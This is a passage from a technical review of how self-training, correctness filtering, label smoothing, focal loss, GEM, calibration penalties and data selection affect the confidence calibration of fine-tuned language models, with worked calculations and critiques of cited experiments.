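Developers who have no way to check answers often use the model itself to select its training data. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block et al., 2024) gives a theory of this practice. Developers sample $N$ responses to each prompt and score them with the model instead of an outside judge, for example by log-probability. They then keep the response with the highest score and train on it with ordinary SFT. Majority voting fits the same scheme if the score is the total probability of all responses that reach the same answer.

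For log-probability, they call a model sharpened if it gives the original model's most likely response $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of prompts. SFT can achieve this only if the samples include $y^*(x)$ often enough. A response with probability 0.05 appears at least once in 50 samples 92 percent of the time, but one with probability 0.01 does so only 39 percent of the time. They prove that the number of samples needed grows with the average of $1/\pi(y^*(x) \mid x)$.

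The theory explains how a model can improve without learning anything new. A model's most likely complete response is hard to find, because choosing the most likely token at each step can lead to a different response. If the most likely response tends to be right, training the model to produce it raises accuracy. In experiments, this training improved the small model Phi-3.5-mini by a relative 19 percent on competition maths, compared with choosing the most likely token at each step, but by only 2 percent on grade-school maths. These figures are favourable because the researchers picked models and tasks that looked promising and reported the best checkpoint. In tests that selected responses without any training, the method sometimes lowered accuracy, either because the model's probabilities did not reliably indicate which responses were correct or because short responses with little reasoning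 had the highest probability.

The theory does not address calibration, but it implies that sharpening can raise a model's confidence without changing the answer it gives under greedy decoding. Once $y^*(x)$ has a probability above one half, picking the most likely token at each step is certain to produce it, and further sharpening only raises that probability.

A majority filter can also entrench a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives the wrong option a probability of 0.60 and the right one 0.40. Each round, it takes a majority vote among three samples and learns to match the votes. The wrong option wins a vote with probability

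$$f(p) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p),$$

so over five rounds its probability goes from 0.60 to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. The right option wins 35 percent of the first votes, but by the end it would win only about one in 400.

Across many questions, this can look like progress. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.60 to its top option on each of ten such questions and is right on six, so it is calibrated. After five rounds, its confidence is 0.97 on all ten, but its top option is still right on only six, which leaves an overconfidence gap of 0.37. Yet the accuracy of a single sampled answer has risen from 52 to 59 percent, because the model now samples its top option almost every time.

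Most experiments with majority votes use reinforcement learning. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same feedback loop and finds that the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with question difficulty. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), training became much more stable when the votes came from a fixed earlier model rather than the model being trained. Fixed votes stop the feedback, but they don't correct majorities that were already wrong.

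*Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025) tested supervised training on a model's own consensus answers. A small model that reads images and text answered each question seven times, then trained on the consensus answer where agreement was high enough. Its accuracy fell, possibly because the seven answers were so alike that the vote mostly repeated early mistakes.

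*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is often cited for the claim that self-improvement makes models overconfident. The study tested Llama 2 7B Chat and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model on MMLU over several rounds of self-improvement, using basic prompting, step-by-step prompting and fine-tuning. It reports that ECE rose over the rounds and that high-confidence answers became less accurate.

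This is weak evidence about self-training. Both kinds of prompting had the model review and revise its answers without changing its parameters. The fine-tuned models were trained only once, before the rounds began, on self-correction data from another study. Fine-tuning lowered the ECE of Llama 2 and raised that of the DeepSeek model, which was already higher. The paper's abstract recommends recalibrating in every round, but its results show the lowest ECE with a single recalibration at the end.

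### Keeping only correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning adds outside information through its correctness check. Let $v(y, x)$ be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. As Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) show in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, the kept responses follow the distribution

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,v(y, x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,v(y, x),$$

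where $\pi_0$ is the model that wrote them and $Z(x)$ is its success rate on the prompt. Of all the distributions that are always correct, this is the closest to the original model. If two correct solutions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and two wrong ones have 0.4 and 0.2, the targets are 0.75 and 0.25 for the correct solutions and zero for the others. The correct solutions keep their ratio of 3 to 1, but the probability of reaching the right final answer rises from 0.4 to 1.

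The first training step on these responses equals a step of reinforcement learning. If the developers sample a fixed number of responses per question and keep every correct one, the average update at the starting parameters is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[v(y,x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\bigr] = \sum_{y\,\text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x).$$

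This is the policy gradient, the standard update in reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The match is exact only for the first step, because afterwards the model changes while the samples stay the same, and training becomes ordinary SFT on a fixed dataset. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes STaR, ReST and ReST-EM as versions of this procedure.

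A small change in how developers collect the responses changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, consider sampling until each question has the same number of correct responses. The average update is then

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x)}{P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x),$$

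which gives a question with a success rate of 0.1 ten times the weight it had before. When a question has only one correct answer, this is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on that answer.

The difference matters for calibration because cross-entropy is a proper loss and a 0/1 reward is not. Suppose again that a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.60 and is right on 60 percent of questions. Each round uses new questions of the same kind, and the model can't distinguish the ones it gets wrong from the ones it gets right. It can therefore learn only how often its preferred option appears in the training data.

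| Round | Majority vote of three | Every correct sample | One correct sample per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

If the developers keep every correct sample, questions on which the preferred option is right supply more than their share of the training data. If they draw one sample for each of ten questions, they keep on average $6 \times 0.6 = 3.6$ samples in which the preferred option is right and $4 \times 0.4 = 1.6$ in which the other option is right. The preferred option makes up 69 percent of the training data but is right on only 60 percent of questions. If they instead keep exactly one correct sample for every question, the shares are 60 and 40 percent, and the model stays calibrated.

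In practice, developers stop after a limited number of attempts. With eight attempts, a question with a success rate of 0.1 has a 57 percent chance of entering the training set, and one with a success rate of 0.01 has an 8 percent chance. The filter therefore removes most of the questions the model can't answer. The remaining questions resemble the sets of known questions that made models overconfident in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*.

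Davis and Recht point out that a model flexible enough to fit every training question would reach the same optimum under either objective, assigning correct answers a probability of 1. Collecting one correct sample per question therefore does not prevent the model from memorizing those samples over many passes.

### Measured calibration after a correctness filter

Direct measurements are scarce. Sumit and colleagues did not test a correctness filter, which they list as a limitation. The closest results come from Xie and colleagues, who kept the first correct response to each maths or trivia question. This is nearly the procedure in the last column of the table. After SFT, ECE fell from 0.069 to 0.030 on GSM8K and from 0.255 to 0.050 on TriviaQA without documents. AUROC rose from 0.773 to 0.897 on GSM8K and from 0.829 to 0.908 on TriviaQA.

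These improvements are not evidence for the filter, because the model also trained on the yes/no judgments used as its confidence. But we can still use those judgments to compare cross-entropy with a 0/1 reward. The SFT model trained on correct labels for its judgments, while the GRPO model received a reward of 1 for each correct judgment and 0 for each wrong one. Xie and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA answers into ten groups by confidence, and the two middle groups show the difference most clearly.

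| | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, fifth group | 44.0% | 0.457 |
| SFT, sixth group | 63.8% | 0.644 |
| GRPO, fifth group | 44.4% | 0.011 |
| GRPO, sixth group | 66.6% | 0.959 |

With a 0/1 reward, the best policy is to answer "Yes" whenever the chance of being right is above one half and "No" whenever it is below, and the GRPO model nearly did this. The starting model's judgments were already almost as extreme, so GRPO mostly left them uncorrected, whereas SFT corrected them.

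We don't yet know whether filtered answers have the same effect without any training on judgments. Two more versions of Sumit and colleagues' loop could settle this, one that keeps every correct answer from a fixed number of samples and one that keeps a single correct answer per question. If the calculation above is right, the first version should make the model overconfident faster, provided both make only one pass over their data and the test includes questions the model could not answer.

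## Losses that soften the training target

Cross-entropy with a single answer as its target keeps falling until the model gives that answer a probability of 1. Several other losses stop falling at a lower probability or level off faster as the probability approaches 1. Researchers developed most of them for image classifiers, which choose among ten to a thousand classes. SFT applies them to a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens or more, which changes how they affect a model's confidence in an answer option.

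### Label smoothing over four options and over a vocabulary

Label smoothing takes a share $\beta$ of the target probability away from the demonstration's token $y$ and spreads it evenly over all $K$ possible outputs:

$$q(a) = (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{1}[a = y] + \frac{\beta}{K}.$$

With four options and $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 0.925 for the right option and 0.025 for each wrong one. The gradient for a logit is $\pi_\theta(a) - q(a)$, so training lowers the right option's logit once its probability passes 0.925. The gap between the right logit and the others settles at 3.6 instead of growing without limit.

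Label smoothing limits the harm from memorized labels, but it also biases probabilities that were already correct, so it is not a proper loss. For example, if option A is the correct answer to 80 percent of a set of two-option questions, the best prediction for A under a smoothing weight of 0.1 is $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.77$ instead of 0.8.

In SFT, $K$ is the size of the vocabulary. With 128,000 tokens, the target is 0.9000008 for the demonstration's token and about 0.0000008 for every other token. Suppose the demonstration answers a four-option question with "A" and the model matches this target exactly. B, C and D then have a probability of about 0.0000008 each, and nearly all of the remaining 0.1 goes to tokens that aren't options. After rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to one, the model's confidence in A is 0.999997, so smoothing over the vocabulary puts almost no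 cap on option confidence.

A model that matched this target would also be nearly unusable when sampled at temperature 1. It would pick a random token about one time in ten, and only about 1 in 38,000 answers of 100 tokens would contain no random tokens. Short training runs don't bring a model that close to the target, and truncated sampling removes most of the random tokens.

### Calibration after smoothed SFT

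In practice, smoothing works much better than this calculation suggests. Huang and colleagues repeated their SFT runs on three base models with $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows the ECE on MMLU with and without smoothing.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
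| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

Accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points. ECE also fell in every case on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. One of the HellaSwag results is probably a copying error, since the figures for Mistral and Gemma after tuning on Alpaca are identical in every column.

Huang and colleagues found the same result in their multilingual follow-up on GlobalMMLU, averaged over 42 languages. Each cell gives the values for the base model, ordinary SFT and smoothed SFT.

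| Model and dataset | ECE | Entropy over the options, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, OpenHermes | 0.051 / 0.317 / 0.044 | 1.787 / 0.949 / 1.673 |
| Gemma 2 2B, Tulu 3 | 0.051 / 0.185 / 0.043 | 1.787 / 1.247 / 1.717 |
| Mistral-7B, OpenHermes | 0.041 / 0.053 / 0.043 | 1.855 / 1.561 / 1.699 |
| Mistral-7B, Tulu 3 | 0.041 / 0.066 / 0.046 | 1.855 / 1.467 / 1.568 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OpenHermes | 0.023 / 0.071 / 0.032 | 1.593 / 1.345 / 1.521 |
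| Llama 3.1 8B, Tulu 3 | 0.023 / 0.073 / 0.038 | 1.593 / 1.363 / 1.489 |

Smoothing kept the expected calibration error (ECE) close to the base model's and changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. It also reduced overconfidence on Yoruba questions, although the tuning data contained no Yoruba. ECE also fell in all six runs on MMLU-ProX, but the entropy and ECE figures for Llama on that benchmark are inconsistent with each other.

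Smoothing does little to improve task accuracy. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried five smoothing rates from 0.03 to 0.20 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learning to use software tools. Accuracy was at most about three points higher than with ordinary SFT, and at some rates it was lower.

### How smoothing could reach the option letters

The entropy column rules out one easy answer, that smoothing improved ECE without changing the option probabilities. They did become flatter, even though the target barely asks for it. The likeliest reason is that smoothing shrinks all the logits together. Its loss equals

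$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y) + \beta\,(z_y - \bar{z}),$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the demonstration's token and $\bar{z}$ is the average logit over the vocabulary. Smoothing is thus ordinary cross-entropy plus a charge on the gap between the demonstration's token and the average token.

Suppose the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 and a rival 0.05, and the average logit across the vocabulary is 20 below the highest. Scaling up all the logits slightly lowers the cross-entropy at a rate of about 0.15 but raises the smoothing penalty at a rate of 2, so minimising the smoothed loss pushes the logits to be smaller.

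The target sets a gap of about 14 between the logit of the demonstration's token and that of every other token. A model could reach this gap by raising only the logits of irrelevant tokens, which would leave the logits of the option letters unchanged. It could also shrink every logit by 30 percent, which might be easier to learn because it takes one change in scale rather than thousands of separate changes. Shrinking the logits would move two options with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.89 and 0.11, as a temperature of about 1.4 would. This effect would carry over to languages absent from the training data.

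Smoothing might also help by making the model learn less. Ordinary SFT keeps raising a token's logit at any probability below 1, while smoothed SFT stops once the probability reaches 0.9. Base models are already well calibrated, so learning less could preserve more of that calibration. Learning rates could also contribute, because Huang and colleagues searched over four for each model and may have used different ones for the smoothed and unsmoothed runs.

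Huang and colleagues suggest that smoothing produces more diverse internal features, but they base this on theory rather than measurements of the features.

Two experiments could help distinguish these explanations. If smoothing only changes the scale of the logits, ordinary SFT followed by temperature scaling should match its ECE and AUROC. A second run could apply smoothing to the answer letters alone, where it would actually cap confidence at 0.925.

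### Small models with large vocabularies

When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same data, smoothing improved calibration clearly at 8 billion, less at 3 billion and least at 1 billion.

They attribute this to a limit on how certain a small model can be. A language model computes its logits by multiplying a hidden vector of $D$ numbers by an output matrix. Bounds on the sizes of the two therefore bound the logits, and with bounded logits some probability must remain on each of the other tokens. They prove that the entropy of the next-token distribution is at least

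$$\log\bigl(1 + (|V|-1)\gamma\bigr) + \frac{\rho\,\gamma\sqrt{D|V|(|V|-1)}}{1 + (|V|-1)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \exp\left(-\rho\sqrt{\frac{D|V|}{|V|-1}}\right).$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\rho$ combines the bounds on the matrix and the hidden vector. This floor rises with vocabulary size and falls as the hidden vector gets wider. On their account, small models with large vocabularies can't become very overconfident, so smoothing has nothing to correct.

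The theorem doesn't support that conclusion for realistic models. With $D = 2{,}048$, a vocabulary of 128,000 and $\rho = 1$, the floor is about $10^{-13}$, which is too small to restrict the model. It matters only when $\rho$ is much smaller. The floor also applies to the whole vocabulary, while the ECE uses only the option letters. Two letters can have very different logits regardless of how much probability the other tokens have.

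Gemma 2 2B also conflicts with the explanation. It is small and has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, yet it was the most overconfident model and gained the most from smoothing. Huang and colleagues point out that Gemma 2 squashes large logits, which they say allows small models to become overconfident. But squashing makes logits smaller, which raises the entropy floor according to their theorem. Why smoothing did so little for the small Llama models remains an open question. They may have been less overconfident after SFT for reasons unrelated to vocabulary size.

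Smoothing over a large vocabulary also used to take a lot of memory. Memory-saving implementations of cross-entropy keep only the demonstration token's logit and a running total for the denominator, but smoothing also requires the sum of all the logits. For 8,192 tokens and Gemma 2's vocabulary, a standard implementation used 28,000 megabytes to compute the smoothed loss and its gradient. Huang and colleagues' implementation adds up the logits block by block and uses 1,164 megabytes. It took 73 milliseconds, compared with 105 for the standard version and 62 for a compiled version that used 16,000 megabytes.

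### Margins and entropy penalties

Margin-based smoothing charges only for the part of each gap that exceeds a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{k}\max\bigl(0,\; \max_j z_j - z_k - m\bigr).$$

The margin-based loss has the same gradient as cross-entropy while every logit is within the margin of the top logit. When some logits fall further below, the penalty raises each of them by $\lambda/K$ and lowers the top logit by the total of those increases. The loss can therefore leave a well-founded probability of 0.8 unchanged while still limiting the model's confidence in a memorized label.

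An entropy penalty instead rewards spread-out predictions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y) - \lambda H(\pi_\theta).$$

A confidence penalty subtracts $\lambda H(\pi_\theta)$, the weighted entropy of the model's output distribution, from the loss. This adds $\lambda\,\pi_\theta(a)\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(a) + H(\pi_\theta)\bigr)$ to the loss gradient for the logit of token $a$. The penalty lowers the logits of the likeliest tokens and raises the others, with each change scaled by the token's own probability. At first it mainly raises plausible alternatives, because the added term is close to zero for a token with a probability of one in a billion.

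The table gives the confidence that minimizes each loss. In the first case, A is right 80 percent of the time, and in the other two the label is always the same.

| Loss | Two options, A right 80% of the time | Four options, one label | 128,000 tokens, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.77 | 0.925 | 0.90 |
| Margin, $m = 4$, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 0.80 | 0.948 | 0.90 |
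| Entropy penalty, $\lambda = 0.3$ | 0.74 | 0.925 | 0.30 |

Both alternatives behave differently over a full vocabulary than over four options. Nearly every token's logit is more than 4 below the top one, so the margin exempts almost no tokens and the loss becomes ordinary label smoothing. The margin would have to be about 14 to allow a token a probability above 0.9. The entropy penalty does worse, because spreading probability over 128,000 tokens can add a lot of entropy. Even a weight of 0.1, which permits a confidence of 0.9999 among four options, gives a target of only 0.77 over the vocabulary. In both cases, the confidence rescaled over the option letters can still exceed 0.9999.

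Few experiments isolate these two penalties in ordinary SFT. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* uses both, along with label smoothing, but only on questions the model can already answer.

### Focal loss

Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1 - \pi_\theta(y))^{\gamma}\,\log \pi_\theta(y).$$

With $p$ for the labelled answer's probability, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times

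$$g(p, \gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p.$$

At $\gamma = 2$, this factor is 1.22 for $p = 0.1$, 0.60 for $p = 0.5$ and 0.03 for $p = 0.9$, so answers the model already predicts well have almost no effect on training. But the factor stays above zero for all $p < 1$, so focal loss slows the model's approach to certainty but, unlike label smoothing, doesn't cap its confidence.

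Focal loss isn't proper either. Suppose again that A is right on 80 percent of two-option questions. If the model gives A the probability $p$, the expected loss at $\gamma = 2$ is

$$-0.8\,(1-p)^2 \log p - 0.2\,p^2 \log(1-p).$$

When label A is correct 80% of the time and the model gives it probability $p$, the expected focal loss with $\gamma = 2$ is 0.213 at $p = 0.8$. Its minimum is 0.129, at $p = 0.627$, so the prediction that minimizes the loss is underconfident by 17 percentage points. In ten typical examples at $p = 0.8$, the eight labelled A together push the logit for A up by only 0.18, because focal loss gives little weight to examples the model already predicts well. The two labelled B push it down by 1.85. With cross-entropy, both totals would be 1.6, so they would cancel.

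Image classifiers trained with focal loss are often better calibrated on new images. *Improving Calibration by Relating Focal Loss, Temperature Scaling, and Properness* (Komisarenko and Kull, 2024) explains this by splitting focal loss into a fixed function that raises the model's confidence and a proper loss applied to the function's output. For example, the function raises a predicted probability of 0.627 to 0.8. Developers use the trained model without this function, so its predictions are underconfident on the training data. Classifiers are more overconfident on new images than on training images, and the underconfidence partly cancels this.

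For two classes, the function is almost the same as temperature scaling with $1/T \approx 0.95\gamma + 0.85$. At $\gamma = 2$, $T$ is about 0.36, which sharpens the probabilities strongly. In image experiments by Mukhoti and colleagues, models trained with focal loss often needed a temperature close to 1, while Komisarenko and Kull give 1.5 to 3 as the usual range after training with cross-entropy.

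This cancellation depends on how much the model overfits. A classifier trained for hundreds of epochs may be overconfident enough to offset the bias, but a language model that makes one pass over its data may not be. In repeated self-training, Sumit and colleagues found that focal loss made a model underconfident, although the model's confidence ranked answers better.

Other studies of focal loss in language models measure outcomes other than calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy Optimization*, Rege Cambrin, Gallipoli and colleagues (2024) combined cross-entropy with focal loss or one of several other losses from image analysis. They fine-tuned five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on maths problems and multiple-choice questions, and report an average relative gain of 42 percent in exact-match accuracy when using the best loss for each task. The evidence for using focal loss to calibrate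 models in ordinary SFT therefore still comes mostly from image classifiers.

### Losses that preserve diverse output

In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) to address a different problem with SFT, that it makes a model's answers too alike. Cross-entropy lowers the logit of every token other than the demonstration's in proportion to that token's probability. GEM applies more of this reduction to the most likely wrong tokens and less to the rest.

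In an example from the GEM paper, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is the target. Cross-entropy raises the third logit by 0.8 and lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. GEM replaces the probabilities in this update with a sharper version, computed at a temperature $\beta$ below 1. With the paper's setting of 0.7, the third logit rises by 0.83 and the others fall by 0.46, 0.31 and 0.06. The logits of unlikely tokens that the base model had learned to give some probability therefore fall less than under cross-entropy.

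Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that this is the same as applying cross-entropy after dividing the logits by $\beta$:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{GEM}} = \nabla_\theta\bigl(-\beta \log \text{softmax}(z/\beta)_y\bigr).$$

If A is right 80 percent of the time, a model trained with GEM learns to give it a probability of 0.8 at the loss's temperature of 0.7, but 0.725 at the usual temperature of 1. Developers who want calibrated probabilities from a fully trained GEM model should therefore run it at the temperature used in the loss. GEM doesn't cap the probability of a memorized label, but the gradient that raises it shrinks sooner than under cross-entropy. When the label is at 0.9 and the only other option is at 0.1, the gradient on the label's logit has a size of 0.04 instead of 0.10.

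Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on chat data for about three epochs. The entropy of its outputs was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy. The model trained with GEM solved 82.5 percent of programming problems within 100 attempts, compared with 75.5 percent for the one trained with cross-entropy, but the share solved in one attempt hardly differed. Scores on six general benchmarks fell by an average of 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

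Some of the extra entropy must come from the temperature built into the loss. The closest comparison would be a model trained with cross-entropy and sampled at a temperature of about 1.4. Diverse output is not necessarily calibrated, and these experiments did not compare confidence with accuracy. Since broad SFT tends to make models overconfident on exams, GEM might lower their ECE, which would be easy to check.

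Klypa and Cherednichenko combine GEM with the focal factor $g$ in a loss they call TOFU (Tempered Focal). It gives more weight to rare patterns in the demonstrations and keeps the distribution from narrowing, and they report more diverse answers of similar quality. They note that, because of the focal factor, TOFU doesn't minimize a well-defined quantity, so its probabilities have no simple correction like GEM's.

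### Penalizing calibration error directly

A loss can also include the gap between confidence and accuracy itself. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, do this in alternating steps. They sort the training questions into bins by the model's current confidence and compute the accuracy in each bin. That accuracy becomes the target for whichever option the model prefers, and the other options share the remainder. The model then trains on

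$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\bigl\|\,t(x) - \text{conf}_\theta(x)\,\bigr\|^2,$$

where $t(x)$ holds the targets and $\text{conf}_\theta(x)$ the option probabilities. If the model is right on 70 percent of the questions in its top bin, the penalty pulls its confidence towards 0.7 on all of them, including the ones it got wrong.

At best, such a penalty brings the ECE to zero, which a model can reach without answering correctly or distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the penalty alone, all four of their models ended up guessing, with accuracies of 23 to 28 percent and an ECE of at most 0.013. The penalty also uses accuracy on the training questions, so once the model has memorized them, every bin is fully accurate and the penalty pushes the model's confidence toward 100 percent.

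Xiao and colleagues divide models into two regimes at the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Below that threshold, in the "calibratable" regime, training can remove the calibration error without lowering accuracy. Above it, in the "non-calibratable" regime, some calibration error is unavoidable, and they use the penalty to keep it small.

The upper regime looks empty, though, if a model can represent any distribution, as they assume. A model with 85 percent accuracy could then keep all its answers and give each one a confidence of 0.85, which would make its ECE zero. The same works at any accuracy, so no model can be too accurate to calibrate. Overconfidence from repeated training on the same labels explains the trade-off they observed without needing a threshold.

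The experiments used four models that had already been through preference optimization or RLHF. Each model was trained in two ways, with five passes over 3,000 exam questions. One version uses ordinary SFT on the answer letter and omits the penalty, because it made little difference there. The other also trains on the question text and adds the penalty with $\lambda = 1$. The table gives ECE and accuracy on 2,000 other questions from the same exams.

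| Model | Start | Temperature scaling | Label smoothing | SFT on answers | Question text and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195, 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.190, 63.7% | 0.024, 64.1% | 0.090, 83.4% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142, 43.4% | 0.060 | 0.122, 45.2% | 0.038, 44.8% | 0.047, 60.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156, 62.1% | 0.067 | 0.101, 68.1% | 0.054, 66.1% | 0.099, 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201, 63.3% | 0.080 | 0.187, 64.8% | 0.065, 65.1% | 0.098, 83.0% |

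Ordinary SFT gave the best calibration for all four models and also lowered their ECE on ARC-Challenge, which was not in the training data. This kind of improvement, which Xie et al. and Yaldiz et al. also achieved with SFT, does not need a special loss.

The penalty itself did little to improve calibration. Raising its weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 lowered accuracy by 3 to 23 points and noticeably reduced the ECE only for Vicuna, from 0.122 to 0.047. At $\lambda = 0.4$, all four models were worse calibrated than without the penalty.

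The large accuracy gains in the last column suggest that some test questions, or close variants of them, also appeared in the training set. Training on the question text of only 3,000 questions raised Tülu 3's accuracy by 21 points on the exams used in training, but on ARC-Challenge the model did no better than after training on answers alone. If the two sets do overlap, the calibration figures in that column are unreliable too.

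Label smoothing performed far worse here than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. The starting models here were already overconfident, whereas Huang and colleagues used smoothing to keep calibrated base models from becoming overconfident. This difference can't fully explain the result, since SFT with unsmoothed labels repaired the same models' calibration. Temperature scaling also beat smoothing in seven of eight comparisons, counting those on ARC-Challenge.

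*ConfTuner* (2025) avoids the main weakness of an ECE penalty by scoring each answer separately. It trains the model's stated confidence on a scale from 0 to $N$ with the loss

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of stating $i$ and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the Brier score averaged over the numbers the model might state, so the loss is proper. It also rewards a model for stating less confidence in the answers it gets wrong, which no bin average can do.

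### Whole distributions as targets

Label smoothing adds the same uncertainty to every question, whether the answer is obvious or unclear. The ideal target would be the true probability of each answer. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, studied a case in which that target is known exactly. They asked 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters for a random number from a stated distribution, and fine-tuned them to produce each number with its probability under that distribution.

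The soft version trains the model to match the full next-token distribution at every step. Suppose the outputs 1, 10, 12 and 2 should have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and each digit is a token. The targets for the first token are 0.6 for "1" and 0.4 for "2". After "1", the targets are 0.33 for ending the answer, 0.50 for "0" and 0.17 for "2". The hard version is ordinary SFT on numbers drawn from the same distribution, with new draws each time a prompt comes up.

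The error was the average distance between the models' numbers and those the distribution should produce, relative to the distribution's width. On types of distribution absent from training, both the soft and hard versions typically reduced this error by a factor of two to four. The soft version needed 189 training steps and the hard version 1,988, but with equal numbers of steps their results were statistically indistinguishable. This is good evidence that a model can learn probabilities from single answers, as long as training keeps supplying new ones, which ordinary SFT does not.

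The training also affected responses to requests in everyday language, such as naming a random city. The number of first tokens needed to cover 90 percent of the probability grew by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Some models became worse at arithmetic.

In this study, a model is calibrated if its answers match a requested distribution, whether or not its confidence matches its accuracy. A model should spread its answers when someone asks for a random city, but not when someone asks for the capital of France. Baldelli and colleagues tested the models' general abilities with greedy decoding, which can't show a change in confidence. Measuring the models' confidence in each answer option on the same tests would show whether they learned to distinguish the two kinds of request.

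For most factual questions, developers can't specify the right target distribution in advance because it depends on what the model knows. They have to estimate it, for example from how often the model answers correctly.

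## Choosing and relabelling data by familiarity

Developers can estimate how often a model answers a question correctly and use that to decide whether to drop the question from the training data, replace its answer or soften its loss. Each choice also changes what the model learns about its own confidence, and one that reduces wrong answers can still worsen calibration.

### Estimating what a model knows

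Repeated sampling is the most thorough method and takes the most compute. SliCK uses 170 answers per question, and Gekhman and colleagues sampled more than 15 million in total. They also tried an estimate that takes less compute, the probability the model gives that the reference answer is true. When both methods labelled the same share of questions unknown, fine-tuned models could answer many more of the questions the second method had labelled unknown, so more of its labels were wrong.

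Exact matching also introduces errors. In a check of 100 answers that didn't match the reference, 90 were wrong, 6 were paraphrases and 4 were more or less specific than the reference. If a model always wrote "the US" where the reference has "United States", exact matching would class the fact as completely unknown to the model.

The categories are also noisy. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) sorted about 170,000 facts twice with the same model. About 10 percent of all the facts changed category, as did 22 percent of those first sorted as MaybeKnown.

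Success rates estimated from fewer samples are noisier. *Uncertainty Under the Curve* (2025) tested selecting maths problems by the model's success rate over four attempts at each. A problem that the model solves half the time then has a one in eight chance of appearing to be always or never solved. Training on data selected by a score based on the entropy of the model's predictions, which takes a single pass, gave higher accuracy on competition problems than training on data selected by success rate.

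The loss on the reference answer takes almost no extra computation, because training already calculates it, but it reflects wording as well as knowledge. A model that knows the capital of France but tends to reply in full sentences gives the bare answer "Paris" a low probability. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* measured this effect on two sets of open-ended questions. Brief ordinary training on the style of the answers raised the AUROC for separating known from unknown questions from 0.73 to 0.89 on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, and from 0.71 to 0.91 on MedMCQA.

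During training, the loss distinguished known from unknown questions with about 99 percent accuracy for multiple-choice questions and 84 percent for open-ended ones. The multiple-choice figure is less impressive than it looks, because a loss below 0.69 means the right option has a probability above one half and must therefore be the model's answer.

Scores from one model may be of little use for another. *InstructDiff* (2026) selects data by comparing the entropy of two models. It found that models from the same family shared 60 to 64 percent of their selected examples, while models from different families shared 15 to 20 percent. The method keeps 10 to 20 percent of the data, so two random selections of that size would share 10 to 20 percent of their examples.

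### How selection changes the best confidence

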